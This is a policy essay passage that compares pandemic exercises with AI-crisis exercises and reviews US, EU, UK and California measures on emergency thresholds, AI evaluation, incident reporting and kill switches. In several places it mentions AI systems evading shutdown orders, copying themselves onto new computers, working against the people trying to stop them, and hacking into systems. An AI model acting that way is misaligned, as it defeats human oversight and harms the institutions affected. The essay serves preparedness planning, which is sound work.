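Crimson Contagion is a less damning case than Cygnus because the government had little time to act on it. The United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case in January 2020, five months after the main exercise. That was too short a time to build a mask industry, but long enough to decide which agency would be in charge. The federal government moved the leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA only in March 2020, when the pandemic was already under way. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office,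 which audits the federal government for Congress, added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk programmes, partly because roles were unclear.

### False assurance or ignored warnings

These cases could be read as evidence that exercises do harm by making governments feel prepared. The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure the public about disasters nobody could manage, and an exercise can make such a plan more credible. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which included exercises among its measures, ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second.

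The exercise reports themselves were not reassuring, however. The Cygnus report showed that Britain was not ready. Ignored warnings better explain the unfinished work on social care and the American confusion over leadership.

The argument that exercises give false assurance is more convincing when it concerns the choice of scenario. Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, so participants didn't have to decide how to stop it from spreading. Acting on all 22 lessons would have improved Britain's ability to cope with mass illness but done little to help prevent it.

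But Britain had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak too. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials held Exercise Alice, a tabletop exercise on a MERS outbreak. They asked for a study of how South Korea had used quarantine and for a system to collect data on patients' contacts, which were close to what Britain still lacked in 2020. On this evidence, the failure to follow through did more damage than flaws in the exercises, although a narrow set of scenarios made it easier to overlook what was missing.

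Organisers of AI exercises can reduce both problems by listing in each after-action report the dangers the exercise did not test. After the bank exercise, for example, a ministry could complete every repair on its list and still not know what to do if its own AI agents began sending false payments.

### What governments have adopted on AI

Officials and analysts who take part in simulated AI crises tend to ask for the same things. Four requests stand out in the European cabinet exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe: a threshold for declaring an emergency, an independent ability to assess AI models, regular information from developers, and prepared plans. By early December 2026, several governments had adopted some of these measures.

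| Request | In force | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency threshold | The US sets one for a model's cyber abilities. The EU and California define incidents that developers must report. | A public rule for when an AI incident becomes a national emergency |
| Independent assessment | Britain, France and the US have public bodies that evaluate AI. | Legal power for those bodies to act on what they find |
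| Information from developers | The EU and California require incident reports. The US federal government relies on voluntary access. | Reports fast enough to help during an attack |
| Prepared plans | The US has a voluntary playbook for sharing information. | A tested plan that binds companies as well as agencies |

The American threshold is based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials could use this threshold to identify a dangerous model before its release, but it would not help them decide whether three failed banks are a national crisis.

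A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July comes closer. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The triggers include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, and a model that tries to evade a shutdown order. The bank attack would probably cause $100 million of damage within a day, but officials might need weeks to prove it. The trigger would work better if it required only a credible estimate of the damage.

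Other proposals leave more to judgement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that California's recommendations of November 2026 would allow a shutdown in an "emergency", and that a federal outline released the same week refers to "serious and immediate danger", apparently without specifying what evidence would be enough. Computer Weekly reports that several British MPs backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Drafters could test such wording in an exercise by giving several groups the same ambiguous evidence and seeing whether they agree that the trigger has been met.

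Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) suggest separating minor losses of control over AI from serious ones by the level of economic damage at which American agencies already treat an event as national. Officials know this threshold, but it works less well for an AI system that is copying itself onto new computers every hour and has done little damage so far.

Independent assessment has advanced furthest. Britain founded AISI in 2023, and France announced a national institute for evaluating AI in January 2025. Both predate the European exercises, so they cannot have resulted from them. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the June order added classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a draft House bill would establish CAISI in law and have it certify independent auditors.

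These bodies still cannot force a company to do anything. According to The Future Society, AI safety institutes have expertise but no enforcement powers, and the regulators who hold those powers often lack the expertise to use them. CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, so even the institutes have less expertise than the developers.

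Governments now receive information more reliably, but often slowly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which Stix and colleagues note include loss of control. California generally allows 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Even if the bank attack counted as a reportable incident, with a bank failing every six hours, a company could obey the law and still report it only after four banks had failed.

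At the federal level, the June order invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Moran, 2026) proposed requiring certain developers to report incidents to the commerce secretary, and the *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) proposed wider federal oversight. Neither bill had become law.

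Public evidence is weakest for prepared plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles in 2025. A principle alone does not specify whom a duty officer should call. Chatham House argues that complete improvisation would take too long in an AI crisis and recommends preparing tools for particular situations. Some governments may have secret plans, which can still work provided the companies and banks they depend on have seen the parts that involve them.

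Researchers have begun to write plans that governments could borrow. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. For a hostile system, he proposes measures in three increasingly drastic steps, from isolating particular systems to shutting down power supplies. He also argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can survive it. The bank exercise could test that idea by giving half the groups a hospital network with a working backup. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made society's resilience to AI failures a separate research priority, though their agenda does not commit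 governments to act on it.

### Whether exercises deserve the credit

CISA says that its exercises helped refine its playbook, but no known document links any of the other measures described here to an AI exercise. The June executive order doesn't mention one. Experts were also asking for many of the same things in ordinary reports, so a law passed the year after an exercise produced a similar request does not show that the exercise led to it. For instance, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) were already examining how the US government could detect and prepare for AI emergencies, drawing on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning.

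The influence of real incidents on policy is easier to trace than that of exercises. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the kill-switch bill, cited the break-in by OpenAI's models in arguing for it. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that this wording followed a series of such incidents at three of the companies.

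An exercise may still have helped in ways that nobody recorded. An official who spent two hours unable to find out who could order a shutdown might later write a better clause on who has that authority. Organisers could ask participants a year later which documents they have worked on and whether the exercise changed any wording, then check the drafts. This would take a few telephone calls per session and give better evidence than a list of policies that happen to resemble the recommendations.

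### Proposals to require exercises

Several groups want exercises to become a routine part of preparing for AI emergencies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers set out how warnings are passed up to the people who can act on them, and hold regular training exercises to test this process. It also calls for better coordination between developers, AI safety institutes and government departments, but its main recommendation on exercises is addressed to developers. A company that followed only that recommendation could learn to alert its own chief executive quickly and still fail to reach the cybersecurity agency in an emergency.

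The Future Society goes further. Its report draws on a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London on 4 December 2025, part of an annual event called the Athens Roundtable. The report found that many organisations have response plans they have never tested, so that their capacity exists "on paper only". It recommends different duties for different bodies:

- Legislators would require major developers and deployers to show that they can respond to an incident before they release a high-risk system. They would also create emergency powers with explicit thresholds for using them.
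- Regulators would bring companies and public bodies together for tabletop exercises.
- Companies would hold regular drills based on realistic scenarios and learn from real incidents.

The recommendations had notable support at the meeting but not consensus. Some participants thought that requirements imposed before any harm occurs would be burdensome and speculative, and that opponents would call them overreach. These objections are weaker for exercises than for most rules, because a half-day rehearsal costs a large AI company very little and does not stop it from releasing anything.

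### Who has to take part today

None of the AI laws and commitments described here is known to require developers and governments to rehearse an emergency together. California and the EU require developers to deal with serious risks and report incidents, which a company can do without practising with the officials who will receive its report. The June executive order does not require exercises.

The published terms of the White House accord don't include a joint drill either. Its signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set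 dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The standards would be an easy place to add a joint drill, and an auditor could then ask to see the times of the calls made during it.

Older laws come closer to covering the bank attack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to test their plans for computer failures at least once a year. It also allows, but does not require, European financial regulators to organise wider exercises based on cyberattacks. A regulator could already invite an AI developer to such an exercise, but the developer could decline.

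American nuclear plants must hold an emergency exercise every two years with the state and local authorities responsible for the surrounding area. A similar rule for AI would have to name the participants, which for the bank attack would include the developer, the cybersecurity agency, the central bank and a few commercial banks. The rule could also require each exercise to test the fixes promised after the last one. The same requirement after Cygnus would have exposed the unfinished work well before 2020.

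Companies that are required to take part in an exercise can also treat it as a formality. Participants at The Future Society's meeting worried that compulsory incident reporting would produce poor reports written only to satisfy the rules, and a company could choose an easy scenario for the same reason. The regulator should therefore write the scenario and keep it secret until the day. The requirement would still not apply to an open-weight developer in another country. The banks and agencies would have to rehearse a scenario involving that developer's model without the developer, just as they would have to respond without it in a real attack.
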